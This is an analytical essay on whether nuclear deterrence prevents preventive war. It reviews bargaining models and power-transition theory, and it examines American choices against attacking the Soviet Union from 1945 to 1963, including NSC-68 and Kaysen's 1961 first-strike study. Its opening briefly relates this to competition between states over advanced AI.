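# Nuclear deterrence as a barrier to preventive war between great powers

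## The argument that a secure second strike rules out preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. The political scientist Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example because it aimed to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since 1945 the strongest states have held nuclear weapons and have fought no general war with one another, and many scholars of international relations connect the two facts. The strongest form of their argument is that no rival will attack a state whose nuclear forces can survive the attack and strike back, however fast the balance of power is shifting in that state's favor.

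The argument also matters for competition over advanced AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might shift power between states faster than industrial growth ever has. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the standard theory of preventive war to a race for superintelligence. If a secure nuclear force does rule out preventive war, a nuclear-armed state that leads in AI has little reason to fear a preventive attack by a nuclear-armed rival that is falling behind. But AI might also help an attacker find and destroy nuclear forces, which could weaken this protection just when the leading state needed it. Judging either possibility requires knowing why, and under what conditions, nuclear weapons would prevent this kind of war.

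### Why a declining state might attack

War is wasteful, because two states that can roughly predict how it would end could agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that leaders conceal their strength and bluff about their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side hides anything. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both sides prefer to war may fail. In Kocher's account of preventive war, the rising state would like to promise restraint and the declining state would like to accept the promise, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is the stronger one.

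Fearon argues that a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled the Gulf's oil would have had considerable leverage over a country that depended on that oil. Fearon thinks this motive has mattered more in practice than the fear of imminent attack, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive one.

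A preemptive attack has a different trigger, which is the attacker's belief that the other side is about to strike. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. No peaceful settlement will hold if striking first, rather than waiting for the other side to strike, raises the attacker's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later showed that preemptive and preventive war share one mechanism. A state that holds back from a first strike gives its opponent the advantage of surprise, which is itself a sudden shift in power. In both kinds of war, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger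 than the surplus the two sides would save by not fighting.

There are reasons to expect preventive wars to be rare even without nuclear weapons. Kocher reports an argument by his colleagues Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that shifts in power large and quick enough to be dangerous almost always come from a decision to arm, and hardly ever from uneven economic growth. Weapons take years to build, so a stronger state that can see the program can threaten to strike before it is finished, and the weaker state, knowing this, will not start one. On this reasoning, war requires uncertainty, either because a program is hidden or because an innocent one looks suspicious, as Iraq's did. Kocher took some comfort from this about the United States and China. Acquiring nuclear weapons is among the easiest ways to gain power suddenly, but a state can do it only once, and China did it in 1964. The only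 other candidate he saw was a large ocean-going navy, which would take decades to build in plain view. He did not list AI, which may advance faster than shipbuilding and be harder for outsiders to measure.

### The nuclear revolution

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* summarizes the broader claim that scholars call the nuclear revolution, which is that such a state can protect its independence without defending its borders in the traditional way, because it can threaten an attacker with losses greater than any gain. Counterforce strikes target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, not its cities. The most ambitious is the disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a disarming strike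 against a state is feasible, that state does not have a secure second strike.

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, saw most of this in 1946. He wrote that armed forces had until then existed chiefly to win wars, and that from now on their "chief purpose must be to avert them." Extracts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* show that he thought the bomb was new because it packed years of violence into days, since TNT and incendiaries could also level a city. Thomas Schelling, an economist, added in the 1960s that a state could now hurt its enemy terribly without first defeating its army, and could use that power to bargain. Texas National Security Review's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* describes a memo he wrote on the Berlin crisis, when overwhelming Warsaw Pact forces surrounded the western half of the city. Schelling urged brandishing nuclear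 weapons there for a different purpose than American planners intended. By 1989 Robert Jervis, a political scientist, was arguing that force and the threat of force no longer served foreign policy as they had in earlier eras.

The political scientist Alagappa, in *Exploring Roles, Strategies, and Implications*, traces the argument to three properties of nuclear weapons: the speed and scale of the damage they cause, the lack of any significant defence against them, and their usefulness only for punishment, since they cannot take or hold ground. Together these produce mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other's cities no matter who strikes first, so victory is no longer worth having.

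Kenneth Waltz tied the argument most directly to preventive war. In a much-debated paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that these weapons discourage a state from striking before its advantage is gone, and he gave several reasons. The closer an attacker comes to a large gain, the more surely it invites retaliation, so only small gains are safe to pursue, and small gains are a poor reason to fight. A state defending its own territory can also be presumed to care more than the state trying to take it. Finally, leaders grow careful when a mistake could have enormous consequences. Waltz contrasted Britain and France's careless entry into the Crimean War with Kennedy and Khrushchev's caution during the Cuban missile crisis.

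Waltz's remark on prediction is the most relevant to shifting power. In a conventional war a small edge can decide the outcome, and governments convince themselves that they have one. In a nuclear war a cruder estimate is enough, because the exact ratio of forces hardly matters to a leader who has to ask whether he will lose two cities or ten. New technology therefore upsets the balance less than it used to. The British battleship Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete in 1906 because battleships had to fight one another. Missiles do not, so an old missile that survives and reaches its target is as effective as a new one. Waltz made one exception, for a breakthrough in missile defence.

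Waltz's second argument concerns the state that is considering an attack. A country that relies on deterrence does not need buffer territory or an army equal to its neighbour's, so it does not need to fight to be secure. In Waltz's view, this removes a major cause of war. Nine years later, Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, described nuclear weapons as a source of security at reasonable cost. He eventually went further. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a sceptical review in The National Interest, quotes him as arguing that a small conventional army is as good as a large one if its owner has nuclear weapons, because nobody dares to use the large one. The reviewer observed that in such a world the weak are as strong as the strong. A declining state could then fall behind in everything except the ability to retaliate and still lose little that mattered.

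Waltz's critics found several gaps in his argument. Alagappa traces the oldest to Henry Kissinger and others, who argued in the 1950s that even if total war is irrational, limited war may still be worthwhile, and leaders who trust each other to avoid total war may feel freer to start a limited one. Theorists later called this the stability–instability paradox. Jervis replied that the danger of escalation restrains small wars too. Alagappa also notes that once both superpowers had a second strike, it became clear that nuclear threats deter only a narrow range of attacks. They protect the homeland well, but they protect allies, trade routes and distant clients much less reliably, and a declining great power worries about those as well.

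### The reply from power-transition theory

Power-transition theorists deny that the size of the losses alone rules out war. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler revised it in 1980 after testing it on the record of conventional wars. Kugler and Zagare extended it to nuclear rivals in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990). The theory describes what happens as one great power overtakes another. While the dominant state is far ahead, the weaker one gives way. As the gap closes, the weaker state becomes able to resist, but peace holds because the dominant state designed the international order to its own benefit and has no reason to upset it. If the challenger resents that order, war becomes possible at parity and stays possible after the challenger has pulled ahead. Organski and Kugler found that half of the recorded transitions among major powers had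 led to a major war.

The theory does treat a shift of power as dangerous, but its main aggressor is a dissatisfied rising state. The declining state turns the challenge into a war by refusing to give way. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the aggressor is instead the declining state. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that these models predict rising states will not start wars, since every year of peace improves their position. Monteiro and Debs add that this prediction fits badly with Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which they describe as weak and rising at the time.

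Kugler and Zagare's key premise is that nuclear weapons have enlarged the consequences of war without changing how leaders decide on it. Leaders still compare the marginal gains from fighting with those from holding off. Kugler and Zagare then set out a game in which each state either leaves the status quo alone or challenges it. When the states are at parity and their leaders are cautious and judge accurately, each side ranks a win without resistance first, then the status quo, then war, and surrender without a fight last. Deterrence holds in that game because each side knows that the other would resist.

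They then change only the challenger's leader, making him a risk-taker, which they define as someone who overrates his own strength. He expects his opponent to yield rather than fight, so he makes his demand. The opponent resists, and a war follows that neither leader had chosen. If both leaders are averse to risk, or if the risk-taker is content with the status quo, peace survives. They conclude that a balance of power by itself neither ensures nor prevents peace.

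The weak point in this result is the ranking, which places war above surrender for both sides. A ranking shows only the order of outcomes, not how much worse one is than another, so a war that cost a province and a war that cost every large city would produce the same game, provided that surrender still came last. Waltz would say that nuclear weapons change the order, and that a leader who might lose everything does not treat his opponent's surrender as a certainty. Kugler and Zagare assume the point in dispute, but their argument about the evidence is stronger. Peace since 1945 fits the nuclear explanation, but the conditions for a great war may not have arisen, and observers before 1914 could likewise have credited alliances and the balance of power with the peace of their time. Kugler and Zagare also point out that in a well-known formal version of the standard view, by Michael Intriligator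 and Dagobert Brito, the superpowers entered the zone of stable mutual deterrence only in about 1974. Supporters of the standard view must then explain why neither side attacked during the dangerous approach to that zone, and Kugler and Zagare think those supporters' most compelling answer is luck.

They admitted that their own theory had no direct test either, because no challenger had yet overtaken a dominant nuclear power. They cited as indirect support that every American president since Kennedy had worried about a "missile gap" or a "window of vulnerability". That is good evidence that leaders care about margins in nuclear strength and will spend money on them, but it doesn't show whether they would start a war over one.

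### An illustration in numbers

A small model adapted from Fearon's and Powell's shows where the two camps disagree. Its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose two states share a stake, such as territory, favourable trade or influence over a region, that is worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One of the states is in decline. If it goes to war now, it wins with probability 0.5. If it waits, its chance falls to 0.1 and stays there. The winner keeps the whole stake forever, and war costs the declining state C.

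War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − C, or 5 − C, to the declining state. In the first period of peace, the rising state still wants to avoid a fight, and the most it can offer is the whole stake, which is worth 1. From the second period on, it will leave the declining state only what that state could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 10 − C, or 1 − C. Once C reaches 1, a threat to fight later is not credible, and the rising state can take the whole stake. Peace is then worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks unless C is at least 4. (When C is below 1, the declining state keeps a little in later periods, but too little to match 5 − C, so it attacks there as well.) Fearon's published condition, applied to the same numbers, gives a threshold of 31 because it lets the rising state's later demand exceed the whole stake. With the demand capped at the whole stake, the threshold is 4.

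In this calculation, the rival's nuclear weapons raise C, and the declining state's own weapons raise the value of peace by limiting what the rising state can take later. Fearon came close to describing this second effect, though he did not mention nuclear weapons. He noticed that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would have no reason to attack now. A secure second strike partly provides that commitment, at least for whatever the state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep.

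If its deterrent guarantees the declining state 0.4 of the stake in every later period, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 10), or 4.6, and C need only reach 0.4 to prevent the war. The required cost is a tenth of what it was, although the shift in power is just as steep. If the guarantee were 0.45, peace would be worth slightly more than a war that cost nothing. The guarantee falls short of the whole stake because, as Alagappa argues, nuclear threats protect the homeland better than distant interests.

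These figures assume that the loser of a war forfeits its guaranteed share too. If both states have weapons that would protect 0.4 for them even in defeat, they fight only over the remaining 0.2, war now is again worth 5 − C, and the cost needed to prevent it is again 0.4. If only the declining state has such weapons, they make attack safer for it as well as decline. It can lose the war and still keep its 0.4, so war now is worth 7 − C and the cost needed to prevent it rises to 2.4.

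Powell's model leads to a similar conclusion. In it, war destroys a fraction *d* of the stake, and the declining state makes the offers. If both states are patient, war follows when the drop in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), exceeds *d*. With a drop of 0.4, as in the illustration, the declining state no longer gains from war once it destroys about 29 per cent of the stake. If war destroys half or more, even a drop from certain victory to certain defeat cannot make it worthwhile, so the speed of the shift no longer matters. An all-out nuclear exchange would presumably destroy well over half, provided that the retaliation arrives.

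### The chance that retaliation gets through

Retaliation might fail, so the cost that an attacker should expect is better written as C = *q* × L, where *q* is the chance that retaliation gets through and L is the loss that it causes. The ordinary costs of war would be added to this. L can be far larger than the stake, because the stake is only what the two states are disputing, while retaliation would fall on the attacker's cities. On the model's scale, an L of 10 equals losing the entire stake permanently, and an L of 100 is ten times as bad.

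| Share per period that the declining state's own deterrent guarantees | Most that peace is worth | Cost needed to prevent war | *q* needed if L = 10 | *q* needed if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.4% |

If the loss is great enough, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and a declining state that trusts its own deterrent needs very little discouragement. This supports Waltz, whose point about two cities or ten implies that L is so large that nobody needs to estimate *q* carefully. In the case shown in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, an attacker would have to be more than 99.6 per cent sure of a clean disarming strike, which is a high standard for any plan to destroy an arsenal such as China's mobile missiles.

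Albert Wohlstetter had already attacked the complacent version of this reasoning in the late 1950s. In his RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that the requirements for deterrence were stringent, particularly for forces based close to the enemy, and that a stable balance did not follow automatically once both sides could deliver nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, possessing nuclear weapons determines L but not *q*. For retaliation to succeed, some weapons must survive, someone with authority must still be able and willing to give the order, and the missiles must penetrate any defences the attacker has. An attacker who could reduce the chance of any one of these close to zero would not need to affect the others.

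The attacker also decides on the basis of his own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. A more plausible version of Kugler and Zagare's risk-taking leader could regard nuclear war as intolerable and still attack, if he persuaded himself that the chance of retaliation was one in a thousand when it was one in twenty. Multiplying probability by loss also makes the attack look more acceptable to him, since it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 as no worse than the certain loss of 1, and most governments would surely fear the first more.

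The low thresholds in the bottom row also depend on the declining state's confidence that its forces will keep surviving. A lagging state that expected a rival to use AI to disarm it would lose that confidence and most of the benefit that comes with it.

Both effects are weakest when one side's arsenal is new. A handful of bombers at a few airfields gives a low *q*, and the older nuclear power, whose weapons are safe, can attack at less risk. Waltz conceded that a state in that position might be tempted to destroy a hostile country's new force. The United States had this advantage over the Soviet Union after 1945.

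## The United States from 1945 to 1963: a nuclear lead and no attack

The United States had the only nuclear weapons until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and it kept a large lead for more than a decade afterward. Its leaders expected the lead to shrink, so the logic of preventive war gave them good reason to attack while it lasted. Some Americans urged them to, but no president did. Government papers from 1949, 1950 and 1961 record what officials thought an attack would achieve and what harm would follow, and they make it possible to judge how much of this restraint came from Soviet nuclear weapons.

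### The Americans who wanted a preventive war

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) begins with a note that President Truman wrote to himself in June 1946. In it, he proposed to stock up on atomic bombs, "drop one on Stalin" and then set up a free world through the United Nations. The note reads more like an outburst than a plan. The United States had only about nine bombs that summer, and Truman took no military step against the Soviet bomb program, although he knew about it.

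The public argument over preventive war peaked in August 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and American troops were fighting in Korea. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. About a week later, a newspaper quoted Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, as saying that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. The mathematician John von Neumann also favored striking early, and before the Soviet test the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

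Officials had already considered the idea that spring in *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy written for the National Security Council by a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning. *NSC 68* summarized the case for war without naming anyone who made it. Supporters held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and refrained from all-out force only because it did not yet suit the Kremlin. Some added that democracies would never mobilize enough to push Soviet power back unless they were fighting. *NSC 68* called this last argument powerful in the light of history.

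Neither point depends on American decline, but the same paper discusses decline elsewhere. Nitze's team feared a disastrous situation around 1954, once the Soviet Union had enough fission bombs and possibly a thermonuclear one. They also predicted that if the United States withdrew to its own hemisphere and the Soviet Union came to control Eurasia, many Americans would eventually favor a surprise attack as a desperate way to restore the balance. The team thought the Soviet Union probably wouldn't wait for that attack, so the American motive for preventive war would give the Soviets a motive to preempt it.

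### What atomic bombing could have achieved

An attack in these years would have relied on a fairly crude weapon. In May 1949 a committee of six officers evaluated the opening phase of the US war plan of the time, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the bombers' chances of getting through. The report's figures are therefore close to the best result the plan could have produced.

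On that assumption, Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, and the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage. The bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties in cities with 28 million inhabitants. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many lives between 1941 and 1945 and had kept fighting. Harmon and colleagues did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to weaken its leaders' hold on the country. They thought it would confirm Soviet propaganda for most people and increase their will to fight.

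The committee expected that Soviet armies would still be able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East despite the bombing. They would weaken only later, as fuel ran short, and the committee could not say when the shortage would become critical because nobody knew how much fuel the Soviet Union had stockpiled. Intelligence estimates put the heaviest Soviet fighting in roughly the first 90 days, and by then the Soviet Union might have overrun most of Western Europe. Much of the bombing's effect might therefore come too late to save it.

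Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bombs used early in any war with the Soviet Union, since nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. Their report supports atomic bombing as part of a long war. Anderson's confidence that a week would be enough rested instead on the hope of destroying the Soviet atomic program itself. American intelligence on that program was poor, and Bas and Coe describe the means of monitoring it as rudimentary.

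### Why NSC-68 rejected war

A year later, Nitze's team reached a similar military judgment and put it first among their reasons against preventive war. They thought an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. The struggle that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, much of what the United States was trying to protect.

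The National Security Council paper also objects to a surprise attack on moral grounds. Such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would probably rally to the war but would find responsibility for it "morally corrosive." Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the United States had exhausted peaceful means, which would make it harder to build a decent international order afterwards. The paper rules out an attack on these grounds unless it is demonstrably a counterattack against a blow that is under way or about to fall. It therefore forbids preventive war but leaves room for preemption. The same passage describes landing the first blow as increasingly valuable and urges readiness to strike before a Soviet attack arrives.

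Nitze's team could reject preventive war on moral grounds partly because they had an alternative. American national product in 1949 was $255 billion, against about $65 billion for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government already devoted about 40 per cent of its resources to the military and to investment and could perhaps reach 50 per cent. The United States devoted 22 per cent to those purposes and foreign aid, and could go above 50. The country was losing ground because it was making much less effort than it could, so a greater effort could stop the decline. In the models described above, a declining state attacks because it cannot reverse its decline. Nitze's team proposed to use the remaining atomic lead as cover for rearmament, which would push the dangerous date of 1954 further into the future. They admitted that the build-up also carried a risk of war.

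### Eisenhower raises the question and closes it

Preventive war was considered again under Eisenhower because the alternative was expensive. In the summer of 1953 he had three teams argue for rival strategies, one of which aimed to roll back Soviet control at a substantial risk of general war. While listening, he noted that global war as a defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms.

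A few weeks later Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, in a different mood. If the Soviet leaders refused any honest control of nuclear weapons, he reasoned, the United States would have to be ready at every moment to inflict a greater loss than it might suffer. If that contest went on indefinitely, its cost would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. The country would then have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment."

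The motive here differs slightly from the one in Fearon's account. Eisenhower worried less about the terms a stronger Soviet Union might impose than about what an endless arms race would do to the United States. But in both cases, peace gets worse with time. Eisenhower chose to make the contest cheaper. The strategy he approved that October relied on nuclear weapons instead of large standing armies, and officials stopped treating the liberation of Eastern Europe as a practical aim.

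Preventive war was proposed again in the spring of 1954, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the nation's founding principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and by December he had rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war in his basic statement of security policy. At the time, few Soviet aircraft could have reached American cities and returned.

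### The first-strike study of September 1961

By 1961 the Soviet Union could hit the United States, though with forces that an attacker might hope to destroy on the ground. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reproduces a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence chiefs briefed President Kennedy on plans for a first strike. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that the United States would have a period of missile superiority in late 1963, perhaps enough for a successful attack. Their belief is not evidence that Kennedy shared it.

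Two months later, Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, worked out what a first strike might involve. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wrote the study during the Berlin crisis. In June the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given the West until December to settle the city's status, and in August the Berlin Wall went up. Western forces in Berlin could not win a ground battle there. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, explains that Kaysen wanted to give the president an alternative to the existing war plan if a fight over the city went badly. The study therefore concerned escalation in a war already begun, not preventive war. It is relevant here because it assesses in detail whether the United States, with its enormous nuclear lead at the time, could have disarmed the Soviet Union.

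The existing plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing dated eight days after Kaysen's memo, describes it as the optimum use of American atomic forces in the initial attack. Whatever had started the war, the plan would have sent bombers and missiles against airfields, missile sites, government centers and cities together, in every Communist country on its target list. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives estimated deaths of 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Kaysen asked whether Kennedy would really be ready to launch such an attack if the Soviet army repulsed a three-division advance on the road to Berlin.

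His alternative began with the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He assumed 400 Badger medium bombers with 800 megatons between them, 40 Bear heavy bombers with 160, a smaller number of Bison heavy bombers with 320, and 52 intercontinental missiles with 364. The total was about 1,640 megatons, more than three-quarters of it carried by bombers. (The surviving transcription lists 30 Bisons with four one-megaton weapons each, which would give only 120 megatons, so the number of aircraft or the Bison total must be wrong.) The bases had no protection against blast, and many Badgers could reach America only by refuelling at a few northern airfields.

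From this he derived the size of the raid:

- The essential targets were 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases and at most 8 missile sites with two aiming points each, which makes 88 aiming points.
- The staging bases could wait an hour, because bombers would not yet have reached them. That left 62 points for the first wave.
- About a third of those, 21, lay close enough to another target for one aircraft to bomb both within 15 minutes or so. The first wave therefore needed 62 − 21 = 41 bombers over their targets.
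- Allowing for the loss of a quarter of the aircraft on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace.

The aircraft would cross the border at many points and at low altitude, where American intelligence thought Soviet air defences were weak. Immediately afterwards, fighters and carrier aircraft would attack another 25 aiming points near the western Soviet border, evidently the missiles that threatened Europe. Ballistic missiles would have been faster, but the United States expected to have only 189 of them over the following eight or nine months, with poor reliability and uncertain accuracy.

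| | First-strike study | SIOP-62, alert force | SIOP-62, full force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming points | 88, of which 62 in the first wave | 480 | 1,077 |
| Aircraft and missiles | 55 bombers in the first wave | 874 | about 2,300 |
| Expected Soviet deaths | Probably little more than 500,000, perhaps up to 1 million | 37% of the population | 54% of the population |

The difference in Soviet deaths was part of the strategy. The United States would hold back most of its forces, tell Khrushchev that it had hit only military targets, and threaten to attack Soviet cities if he attacked American ones. Kaysen thought this might persuade Soviet leaders not to use any surviving weapons, but admitted that this was speculation.

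The study's minimum estimate of American deaths under SIOP-62 was 16 million. Deaths after the smaller raid would depend on how many Soviet weapons survived, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all. If only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a handful of large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. One of the Soviet missiles in the table carried 7 megatons, about 0.4 per cent of the total. A raid that destroyed more than 99 per cent of Soviet striking power could therefore still leave enough to kill several times as many Americans as had died in all the country's previous wars.

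He did not claim that the raid could be that thorough. There might be more missile sites than he had counted, some bombers might be in the air or at other fields, and missile submarines might be at sea. He called his figure for losses on the way "quite arbitrary," and it made no allowance for Soviet air defence. Unredacted cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that the planners of SIOP-62 sought up to 97 per cent assurance of destroying their first 200 aiming points. As a rough calculation, if each of the 62 points in the first wave had a 97 per cent chance of destruction, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 62 would be about 15 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 16 missile points would be about 61 per cent. Across SIOP-62 as a whole, the chance that at least one weapon would explode on a given point averaged 87 per cent. At that rate, the chance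 of hitting all 16 missile points would be 11 per cent.

If the first wave missed a Soviet missile, later waves might still have had time to destroy it before launch. Burr cites a report to Kennedy that a missile on routine standby, unfuelled and with its equipment cold, took up to three hours to launch. With a crew on alert and the missile fuelled, the launch took five to ten minutes. Success therefore depended on surprise, which would be hardest to achieve during a crisis over Berlin.

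Kaysen was still cautiously favorable and saw a fair probability of substantial success. His main argument was that the president might have to choose between this raid and SIOP-62, with no option of doing nothing. A plan that risked 5 million American deaths looks reasonable if the alternative is 16 million. The alternative to a preventive war is continued peace, so the same risk is a strong reason not to attack.

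The proposal was not adopted. Kennedy received a summary on 19 September and sent his commanders a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, told him that he doubted the latest intelligence, which put the Soviet Union's missile pads at only about 20. Power recommended striking first if general war was inevitable and the key Soviet targets had been located. Kennedy made no recorded comment and asked how long the Soviets took to launch their missiles. In October General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62, and Burr treats his reply as a tacit rejection of the proposal. The crisis eased that month when Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

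Two years later an official study ended what remained of the idea. On 12 September 1963 the National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated the results of a nuclear war for both sides, reported that neither could emerge from a full exchange in the following years without very severe damage, whichever struck first. Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. General Leon Johnson, who presented the findings, said they would be and agreed that the two countries had reached a stalemate. Kennedy concluded that preemption was not possible. Some officials had expected the period of superiority to arrive that same season.

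### The Cuban missile crisis

Between the two studies Kennedy took his largest risk of nuclear war, possibly for a preventive reason. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles arriving in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, prepared an air strike and an invasion, and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on the 13th day of the crisis, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

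The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars come from dominant states that fear a deep decline. Besides accepting its decline or launching an all-out war, such a state can start a crisis, which may halt the decline but may also escalate against the wishes of both sides. It will run more of that risk the more it fears the future. In Copeland's reading of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was still far ahead in 1962, but the missiles would narrow the gap, and Kennedy accepted a real chance of nuclear war to prevent that. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that the president had put the chance of war between one in three and even.

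Some evidence supports Copeland's explanation. The Soviet plan called for 40 launchers in Cuba. A year earlier, American intelligence had counted about 20 pads on Soviet territory for missiles that could reach the United States. Missiles in Cuba would also have given American bomber bases very little warning of an attack. But while the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles changed the military balance substantially, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought they did not change it at all. Kennedy spoke more about appearances and his public warnings to Khrushchev. He would have acted in much the same way whether he was defending his word or worried about missile numbers, so the evidence for the motive Copeland proposes is mixed.

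His broader claim is harder to dismiss. Soviet nuclear weapons did not stop the United States from threatening force to prevent an unfavorable shift, even though an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have started a larger war. The danger did affect the kind of force involved. Kennedy chose the blockade over the air strike, and any attack would have fallen on Cuba, not on the Soviet Union. The risk was also greater than Kennedy knew, because Soviet commanders on the island had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have fired without launch codes from Moscow.

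### Weighing the explanations for restraint

Soviet conventional power in Europe is the best-supported explanation for why the United States did not attack up to 1954. Harmon and colleagues and Nitze's team expected the Soviet army to overrun much of the continent regardless of American bombing. Before the first atomic test, Winston Churchill ordered a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet forces on 1 July 1945. His advisers dropped it as infeasible and thought Britain could hope for no more than a fleeting change in Poland. Even without atomic bombs, the Soviet Union could deter an attack by threatening Western Europe, much as it later did by threatening American cities.

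This explanation weakens by 1961, when the United States could have devastated the Soviet Union in a day. In the Berlin study, Soviet strength on the ground was the reason to consider a nuclear first strike.

The second explanation is war exhaustion, which game theorists have modeled formally. As in Debs and Monteiro's argument, a standing threat of preventive war keeps a state from building the bomb. If its rival can never make that threat, the state can agree to give up the weapon in return for concessions. But if the rival cannot credibly threaten war now but will be able to later, the state has a limited time to build the bomb safely, and a commitment problem prevents a deal. On this account, the United States was too tired to fight in the late 1940s, and Stalin built the bomb while he could because he expected American pressure to grow. The missile crisis is then evidence that the United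 States was willing to fight again.

The theory fits the first four years after the war well but the next five less well, because the United States fought in Korea from 1950 and its officials were discussing preventive war more seriously than before. The theory also counts a country's resolve as part of the cost of war. A war in 1962 would have been far more destructive than one in 1947, so the theory is right only if greater resolve outweighed the extra destruction. That is possible, but resolve is hard to measure except by what the country did.

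Bas and Coe argue that the United States also held back because Americans thought they had plenty of time. In their model, each period brings some chance that the rival acquires the new weapon, and leaders act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ greatly from the one that occurs. If a Soviet bomb would cut the American chance of winning a war from 80 per cent to 50, and the Soviet Union had a 5 per cent chance of getting one in the coming year, waiting a year would lower the expected American chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points. If the Soviet chance of success were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 15 points. American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test, so the risk of waiting another year still seemed small when the bomb arrived in 1949. Bas and Coe contrast this explanation with accounts that stress moral qualms or a lack of preparation.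 Their argument cannot explain why the United States held back after 1949, when everyone knew that the Soviet arsenal existed and was growing.

Moral objection could explain American restraint throughout the period, and there is reason to take it seriously, since Nitze's team and Ridgway raised it in secret papers, where they had no public to impress. But the same governments prepared a war plan that would have killed more than 100 million Soviet citizens, so the objection was to starting a war and hardly extended to how one was fought. There were also other reasons not to attack. In 1950 the military case against it was strong, and in 1954 Eisenhower had a cheaper strategy available, so no president had to decide whether moral objection alone was enough to reject a preventive war that looked easy.

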